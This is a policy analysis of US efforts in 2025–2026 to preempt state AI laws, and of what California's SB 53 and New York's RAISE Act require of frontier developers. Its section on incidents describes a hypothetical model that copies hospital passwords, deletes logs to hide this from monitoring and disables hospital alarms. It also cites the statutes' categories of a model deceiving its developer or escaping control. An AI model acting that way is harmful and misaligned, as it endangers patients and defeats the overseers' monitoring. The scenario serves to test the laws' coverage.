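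But the amendment protected these only as examples of "generally applicable" laws that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the amendment would probably not have saved the law Blackburn most wanted to save. They relied partly on a comma that separated the whole list of exempt laws from the burden test, which suggested that the test applied to every item and not only to the last, the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case). The common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, so there would have been little reason to apply the test to it alone. Arnold and Bullock added that companies would go to court over the burden phrase even if other readings were possible.

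Supporters disagreed. The R Street Institute argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that earlier drafts had already exempted generally applicable laws, including civil rights law and the common law, and that the amendment simply named a few more examples. That is true of the list, but the burden test was new. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original because a company could now use the test to escape an ordinary negligence or fraud claim. A coalition of more than 130 groups said that many recent child-safety laws burden AI by design, because states wrote them in response to algorithms and AI. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The critics had the better reading, because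 a law about deepfakes almost inevitably burdens AI more than anything else.

The exemptions would not have protected SB 53 or the RAISE Act on either reading. Neither law is generally applicable, and the amendment's list did not mention catastrophic risk. A state that took the money could not have enforced its law until mid-2030.

| Version | States covered | Length | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
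|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | All | Ten years | Unenforceable, unless rewritten to carry criminal penalties |
| Cruz, 5 June | All, with BEAD money as an added penalty | Ten years | Unenforceable |
| Cruz, 25 June | Those receiving BEAD money after enactment, arguably all | Ten years | Enforceable only at the risk of the state's BEAD grant |
| Cruz, 27 June | Those accepting part of the new $500 million | Ten years | Enforceable if the state refused the new money |
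| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June | Those accepting part of the new $500 million | Five years | Enforceable if the state refused the new money |

### Who lobbied, and what moved Republicans

In its coverage of the vote, Insurance Journal (2025) reported the positions of major AI companies, including Google. According to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, large technology companies and their trade associations asked the White House for federal preemption that spring, then lobbied for the moratorium. Some smaller AI firms had also complained about the cost of complying with different state laws. The think tank granted that these complaints might have some basis but argued that large companies stood to gain at least as much.

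Support extended beyond the technology industry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers warned that a "fifty-state patchwork" could stifle innovation, and the National Retail Federation wanted a pause on both existing and future laws. Cruz argued that one state should not be able to "set AI rules for the entire country", in a one-page summary quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). His argument concerned large states such as California, and it applies more naturally to frontier models than to a state's rules for its own courts or schools.

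State officials formed the core of the opposition. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, as did organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers from across the country wrote to Congress in protest. The National Conference of State Legislatures had objected within days of the clause's publication and did so again after the Blackburn–Cruz deal.

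The other opponents had more specific concerns. Common Sense Media and the Kids Code Coalition campaigned for children's online safety. Songwriters of North America feared for its members' rights over their work and likenesses, and the Writers Guild of America East asked people to call their senators. Dockworkers objected over port automation, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety over state rules on self-driving vehicles. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, used Bannon's programme to attack the compromise for leaving a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the protections for children and content creators.

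Bannon's opposition was a warning to Cruz, because the bill could pass only with Republican votes. Four days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) described a rare alliance between Democrats and hardline Republicans. According to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat, some conservatives believed social media companies had suppressed their views during the pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to do the industry a favor. Others objected to Congress taking power from the states. A Republican governor or attorney general could make that case to a Republican senator far more effectively than a Democrat could.

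Catastrophic risk from frontier models played little part in the campaign against the moratorium. Blackburn's speech before the vote dealt with children, privacy and the rights of entertainers and authors. The statements that Cantwell's office collected against the compromise covered discrimination, deepfakes, robocalls, jobs and road safety, with almost nothing about the dangers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. The campaign protected frontier laws because the moratorium was broad enough to threaten many other groups too. Songwriters, child-safety groups and most governors would have had much less reason to fight a ban that covered only frontier models.

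### The vote of 1 July

The compromise lasted about a day. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents told Blackburn Tennessee would lose its AI protections for children and artists under the deal. On the evening of 30 June, as the Senate worked through a long series of amendments, her office told Axios (2025) that the deal was off. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the entire AI section from the bill.

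Cruz bitterly told the Senate that Trump had praised the agreement the night before and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing groups", among others. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the plan.

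Cruz then withdrew the compromise. Because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the section, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote to keep the section.

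The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, with the Vice President breaking a 50–50 tie. The House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*.

By the time senators voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, its sponsor, Ted Cruz, had abandoned it and recommended its removal, so the tally is not a count of senators who opposed preemption. A senator who favored a moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep this one and would have had to explain that vote to a governor or a group of parents. The number of firm Republican opponents may have been small. Striking the clause took a simple majority, so the 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans. A tie would have kept the clause in, and two other amendments failed 50–50 that same night.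 It is unclear how the vote would have gone if Cruz had kept fighting for the clause.

The section the senators struck would have paused AI laws only in states that took part of a $500 million fund, whereas the House had voted to suspend such laws in every state. That makes the defeat more impressive in one respect, since even the milder, voluntary version had lost its supporters.

The Center for American Progress, which had fought the moratorium, later argued that it failed because of serious drafting flaws and the contortions that reconciliation required, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. It is surely right that opposition to a ban was not near-unanimous, but its explanation makes the problem sound easier to fix than it was. Cruz could have drafted a much cleaner ban in an ordinary bill, but that would have needed 60 votes, including at least seven Democrats,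 and he used reconciliation because he did not have them. Better drafting would not have satisfied the governors either, since they objected to losing the power to regulate.

Neither of the two senators who led the opposition to the moratorium ruled out federal preemption. Cantwell said after the vote that Congress could now work on a national framework. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework". Congress could have met both of her conditions, which concerned children and privacy, without passing any safety rule for frontier models.

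## The AI Action Plan and the defence bill, July to December 2025

Three weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, the White House revived part of the idea in a form that needed no vote in Congress. On 23 July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which contained 103 recommendations, mostly on subjects such as data centers, exports and research. Two dealt with state AI laws. They called for agencies to consider those laws when awarding grants, and for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to check whether the laws interfered with its work.

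### Grants and the "regulatory climate"

According to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, the federal government should not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". But the same sentence adds that the government should respect states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

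The plan assigned this to the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agency spending for the president. The office was to work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs", in which officials have some choice over who gets the money. These agencies would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". This had to be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency could not add a condition that its grant statute did not allow.

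Read strictly, that test would rarely count against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Suppose an agency funds a Californian university to study AI in medicine. SB 53 does not hinder the project, because the university will never train a model with 10^26 operations. The agency would need a much looser argument, perhaps that the law discourages AI companies from working in California and so makes any AI funding spent there less productive. The phrase "regulatory climate" leaves room for such an argument.

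The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025) pointed out that the plan did not explain which laws were burdensome and which were prudent, or which federal funds a state could lose. The plan also did not name anyone to decide. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, raised this at a hearing on 10 September with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025), Kratsios first answered that the agencies funding each programme would decide, then said he would defer to their secretaries. When Peters pressed him, he said the plan "isn't a policy document" but a set of recommended actions.

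Peters then asked whether Michigan would lose money over laws it had just passed, with large majorities from both parties, against using AI for sexual exploitation. Kratsios said he had no control over agencies' budgets and suggested discussing it with the relevant secretaries. If the official coordinating the plan could not exempt a law against sexual deepfakes, California had no way of knowing how an agency would treat SB 53.

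### The FCC looks for a theory

The FCC moved faster. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in mid-September that the agency would look for state AI laws that "inhibit infrastructure build investment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. On 30 September, the day after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the commission issued two notices about barriers to building communications networks and asked about AI in both.

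Carr relied mainly on section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from providing a telecommunications service. Disputes under the section usually concern matters such as the fees that cities charge for laying cable under their streets. In one sentence of a long document on wired networks, the FCC asked whether state laws that "govern or limit uses of AI" might have the same effect. It also invited companies to identify state laws and describe how each had stopped them from offering service.

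This argument would make sense against a state law that restricted phone companies' use of AI to run their networks so tightly that service suffered. Such a law is conceivable, and the FCC asked for examples in its notice on wireless networks. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate companies that train frontier models, and requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan does not prevent anyone from selling telephone service. Section 253 also exempts state rules that are needed to protect "the public safety and welfare" and treat competitors alike. California could invoke that exception if the FCC tried to use Section 253 against SB 53.

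Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, thought the commission would fail at an earlier step. He argued that AI is not a telecommunications service and does not even run on one, because the law classes broadband as an "information service" (quoted in Route Fifty, *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, 2025). FCC commissioner Anna Gomez agreed that the legal ground was weak, calling the agency's authority in this area "dubious at best" and warning against trying to "fulfill a failed congressional effort" (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

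The notice on wired networks was an inquiry, which requests comments and cannot itself change any rule. The wireless notice was a formal proposal, the usual step before a binding rule, but it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for preempting state AI laws, which suggests the FCC was not confident of its own authority. More than 20 state attorneys general from both parties objected, including those of California, Tennessee and Utah. According to the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, they said the notices neither defined AI nor identified a single state law to be preempted, so the FCC would have to publish something more concrete before it could adopt a rule. They also argued that if using AI brought a business under the FCC's authority, the agency could regulate almost the whole economy.

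These notices were the main action that any agency took against state AI laws before December. In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which regulations hindered AI, but the plan had limited that request to federal rules. No agency appears to have withheld a grant from a state over its AI laws before the executive order of December 2025. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of all 103 of the plan's recommendations, traces the link between grant policy and state AI laws to that order.

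### A national standard that nobody had written

Kratsios told the September hearing that there was "only so much that the executive branch can do on its own". He wanted Congress to preempt state laws and argued that differing state rules favor large technology companies with "armies of lawyers" over small ones. That is a fair point about many state laws, but it applies less well to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties.

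Senator Cruz released a legislative framework for AI at the same hearing. One of its five aims was to prevent conflicting state rules. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that Cruz did not describe the federal standard that would replace them. He also announced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations but would not change state laws.

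Pressure for a national rule grew in the autumn. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in an October letter that badly designed state laws threatened AI innovation more than foreign competitors did, according to Mintz's *Federal Preemption in AI Governance*. The large AI developers also wanted a federal standard. On 18 November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China would otherwise catch up. He told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", StateScoop reported.

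### Why the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorises spending for the military. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and members of both parties dislike voting against it. That makes it an attractive bill to attach proposals to when they could not pass alone.

The timing helped too. The House and Senate had each passed a version of the bill by October, and neither version would have preempted state AI laws, according to *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Negotiators were now merging the two versions into a final text, which each chamber normally approves or rejects as a whole. A clause added at this stage would have skipped committee hearings and avoided the kind of amendment Senator Blackburn had used to strike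 the moratorium in July.

The Byrd rule, which had forced Cruz to write the moratorium as a grant condition, does not apply to defence bills, so supporters could have written a direct ban or a federal rule with a preemption clause. But they again needed 60 votes in the Senate, and so at least seven Democrats. Putting preemption in a must-pass bill didn't lower that number. It only made a no vote more awkward, since a senator who objected to the AI clause would have to oppose the entire bill.

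Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, led the effort with Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. The aim was to stave off regulation in New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). SB 53 was due to take effect in six weeks, and the RAISE Act was awaiting the New York governor's signature.

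Nobody published the clause, and the Daily Signal reported on 2 December that Cruz and Scalise had been showing language around Capitol Hill but that its precise wording was unknown. In *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected a clause narrower than the summer's moratorium. Such a clause might win over some Republican states and concentrate on laws like SB 53. MultiState counted 136 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, only 26 of which imposed duties on private developers or users of AI. A clause limited to frontier developers would have left nearly all of these laws untouched.

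### Why the votes were still lacking

Most of the summer's opponents would have found little to object to in a clause that narrow. But they had no text to read, so they had good reason to fear a broader one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, that it would stop states from "regulating and stopping deepfake porn" and from protecting children online. Trump had promised a standard that "protects children AND prevents censorship", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but his allies had no published text to support this. By keeping the clause private, they probably lost their best chance of splitting the opposition.

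Republican governors objected again. Ron DeSantis of Florida called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech" and its inclusion in the defence bill an "insult to voters". Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also criticised it. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, slightly more than in June, according to ARI's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. The president and president-elect of the National Conference of State Legislatures asked for "partnership, not preemption" in a statement quoted by S&P Global (2025). The president was an Illinois legislator and the president-elect was the Republican majority whip in Montana's Senate. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had backed the summer's moratorium to give Congress time to write a national solution, but by November Congress had not produced one.

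Democrats meanwhile threatened the defence bill itself. On 20 November Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged his Democratic colleagues to commit to opposing the NDAA, in a letter published by Sen. Markey's office (2025). The plan depended on Democrats accepting the AI clause for the sake of the rest of the bill. If 41 senators refused, Republicans would have to drop the clause or hold up the annual defence bill over a measure that neither chamber had included in its own version. Every Republican who sided with Hawley would also have raised the number of Democratic votes needed.

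On Tuesday 2 December Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. He told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that preemption was a bill "that you have to build a separate coalition on", according to PYMNTS. He seems to have been right, because many lawmakers wanted to fund the military, but few of them supported the defence bill in order to override state AI laws, and some would have withdrawn their support if it had done so. Scalise said Republican leaders were still looking for another bill to attach preemption to.

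The final text of the defence bill, which lawmakers released on Sunday 7 December, contained no preemption clause. Congress never voted on the clause, so this defeat left no record of who would have supported it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that it might still be the bigger setback. That is plausible, because this time supporters had the president's public backing and did not have to work around the Byrd rule. Early on Monday 8 December, Trump announced that he would sign an executive order creating "one rulebook" for AI, StateScoop (2025) reported. The White House already had a draft, which had leaked in November.

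### Money for the next Congress

Both sides had also begun raising money to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The group supports candidates of either party who favor a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase that NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls an industry euphemism for blocking state enforcement.

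Public First Action, a nonprofit also started in 2025, campaigns on the other side, for AI safety, alongside three super PACs. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, which had supported SB 53. The AI industry was therefore funding both campaigns, though the one for lighter regulation had more money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had passed $140 million by April 2026.

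By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primary elections and Public First Action had spent about $20 million in total. It is hard to see what effect either group's spending had. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Leading the Future's choice of targets was more revealing, since one of the first was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary.

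## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

The RAISE Act changed considerably after the New York legislature passed it in June 2025. The final version largely copies California's SB 53, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated state office to run it. A federal law broad enough to override one would probably override most of the other.

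### How the two laws converged

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom relied on a group of AI researchers he had convened in 2024. SB 53 built on their June 2025 report, according to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

Legislators narrowed the bill as it advanced. In July the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to the definition of a large developer, to spare start-ups. The committee's July analysis explains that the attorney general could still update the definition by regulation, so that the law would keep up with the technology. By September legislators had raised the revenue test to $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to update the definition, dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, and excluded foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) below the compute threshold. The committee's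 September analysis attributes all of these changes to opponents' concerns.

The state Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In a statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

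New York's bill originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one such model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the bill also covered some models made by distillation with as little as $5 million in compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs until it has similar abilities.

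Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. She signed it on the basis of an agreement with lawmakers to rewrite it, according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers introduced the revision, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so on paper it was in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the act to 1 January 2027.

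The amendment replaced most of the RAISE Act's text with language from SB 53. MultiState lists third-party audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines among the provisions removed. The amendment also removed the clause on distilled models but kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

Revenue also replaced compute spending as the test for a large developer, which changes who has the heavier duties. A laboratory that has spent billions on training but sells almost nothing would have been a large developer under the original bill but is not one now. A bank or retailer that trained a single qualifying model would count as one, because the new test includes all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue.

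### Which developers and models the laws cover

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. SB 53's definition of a frontier model, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model whose first run took 9 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model after slightly more than 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, copies this definition almost word for word.

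A developer's duties can begin before its model passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a company qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to exceed that threshold. On the most natural reading, a start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model does not qualify, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

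A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a technology company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A smaller company can write this in an afternoon and include it in the model card that developers usually publish with a release.

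Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Both statutes list the same ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Its transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each new frontier model and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

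Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including models the public may never see. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree.

A "catastrophic risk" exists when a frontier model is sufficiently likely to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition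 excludes risks from discrimination, ordinary fraud and job losses.

Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet. Each developer decides which risks are acceptable, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise very little. New York tries to limit this by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

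Both laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets or information whose disclosure would endanger public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

### Incidents, fines and the offices in charge

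A developer must report a "critical safety incident", of which the statutes recognise four kinds:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

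California's Office of Emergency Services receives these reports. In New York they go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In both states only the attorney general can sue for the main fines, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

Those fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its transparency report and report incidents, but neither statute sets a civil fine for failing to do so. In practice, a smaller developer that ignores SB 53 or the RAISE Act faces little penalty, although in California an employee could still sue it for retaliation.

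New York added an administrative system that California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a state office. The statement names the developer's contacts and, if the developer is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office does not approve models, so the requirement falls well short of a licence. But the office can adopt further reporting and publication requirements by regulation, a power SB 53 does not give California's agencies.

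| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
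| Filing and fees | None | Disclosure statement and share of costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for safety staff | None |
| Clause yielding to federal law | Yes | No |
| Stated territorial limit | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the act. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting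 channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk while working on data centers probably does not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower statute still covers employees who report violations of SB 53, but it is harder to apply to concerns about a danger that breaks no law.

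### One incident under both laws

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue uses a frontier model to maintain its own software and also sells the model to customers in New York. On the morning of Monday, 1 February 2027, an engineer finds that the model has been copying passwords for a hospital network and deleting log entries to hide the copying from the company's monitoring system. Nobody was testing the model for deception at the time. On Wednesday morning the safety team concludes that this behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the company has to report it.

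The company must notify New York by Saturday morning, 72 hours after the safety team reached its conclusion on Wednesday. The deadline is Thursday instead if the engineer's evidence on Monday was enough to support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred. California gives the company 15 days from discovering the incident, so its report is due on 16 February if the engineer's find on Monday counts as discovery, or on 18 February if the safety team's conclusion does.

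Each state requires incident reports to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. If investigators discover that a company's model has disabled alarms on hospital equipment and patients could die, the company has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police. It need not warn either of the offices that handle ordinary reports.

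The public would learn little from the incident reports, which are exempt from both states' public records laws. The agencies publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, and the February incident would probably first appear there in 2028.

The company would have no duty to report if the facts were slightly different. If the model had openly broken into the hospital's network and caused $40 million of damage without hurting anyone, the incident would fit none of the four categories. The company also would not have to report the theft of the model's weights until it led to a death or injury.

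*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which Senator Wiener considered a mistake. McCandlish attributed a similar gap to a compute trigger that was too high. Lowering the trigger would not be enough by itself, because an AI agent can break into another company's systems without injuring anyone, doing a billion dollars of damage, or deceiving its developer. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

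### Clauses about federal law

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The RAISE Act has no such provision, but the Supremacy Clause has the same effect without one, so this difference does not make either law more exposed to preemption.

Both laws are severable, so if a court invalidates one provision, the rest remain in force. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, for instance, developers would still have to report incidents. A challenger therefore has to defeat the duties one at a time or find an argument that defeats them all. Congress could avoid this problem by preempting every state law on the safety of frontier models. California's whistleblower rules might survive even that preemption, since they regulate employers.

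SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If the Defense Department bought a model under a contract that barred the developer from revealing the model's capabilities, the developer would not have to describe them in its transparency report. A federal agency can therefore release a developer from some duties without action by Congress or a court. The word "strictly" probably keeps the exception narrow, and a contract about one model would not normally affect the developer's duties for its other models. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent exception, although a developer could still redact information to protect national security.

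Both states also prepared for a federal reporting rule. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. California can accept a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state, but New York still requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they send the report to federal authorities.

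This partly answers the complaint that developers will have to file the same information with many governments. But the state has to agree to it, and must withdraw its agreement if the federal standard becomes too weak. It also covers only incident reports, so a developer that followed a federal rule on safety frameworks would still have to publish a framework that satisfied California and New York.

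California chose uniform rules within its own borders. SB 53 preempts any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities such as Los Angeles and San Francisco cannot add their own.

### Where the laws apply

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState suggests that this narrower scope may help the state against legal challenges. New York can cite the clause to answer the constitutional objection that a state may not regulate business that takes place entirely elsewhere.

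The limit excludes few important models, however. A developer that sells access over the internet will almost certainly have customers in New York, and the word "operating" could cover even one employee using an unreleased model in a Manhattan office. The limit does exclude a model that a Texas company trains and uses only in Texas.

SB 53 has no such limit. Read literally, its definition of a frontier developer includes the Texas company, even if it has no customers or staff in California. A court would probably avoid that result by assuming that the legislature meant to regulate only activity with some connection to the state. This matters less in California because so many developers are based there. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are in the state. Still, an out-of-state company would have more textual support for arguing that California's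 law reaches too far than for making the same argument against New York's.

### Leading models below 10^26

Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the 10^26 threshold even with reinforcement learning included, which puts them outside the main duties in both laws. According to the disclosure, as quoted by backslashN, many of the models "used considerably less" than that.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue makes it a large one. But nearly all the duties apply to particular frontier models. Anthropic's framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and incident reports legally have to cover only its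 frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold deceived the company's monitoring system, neither state would require a report. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report such incidents, and the RAISE Act does not mention them.

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so even the ban on false statements would not cover a misleading claim about the dangers of a smaller model, though ordinary consumer protection law might. The position is less clear if a developer voluntarily applies its published framework to all its models. The attorney general could argue that the developer must then comply with the whole document. The developer would answer that the legal definition of a framework covers only catastrophic risks, and therefore only frontier models. The developer probably has the stronger argument.

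California's whistleblower rules are the clear exception because they refer to dangers from "foundation models", with no compute threshold. The act would therefore protect a safety researcher at Anthropic who reported a catastrophic risk from any general-purpose Claude model. The wording may be left over from versions of the bill that covered smaller models. The rules still apply only to frontier developers. A company that has never trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

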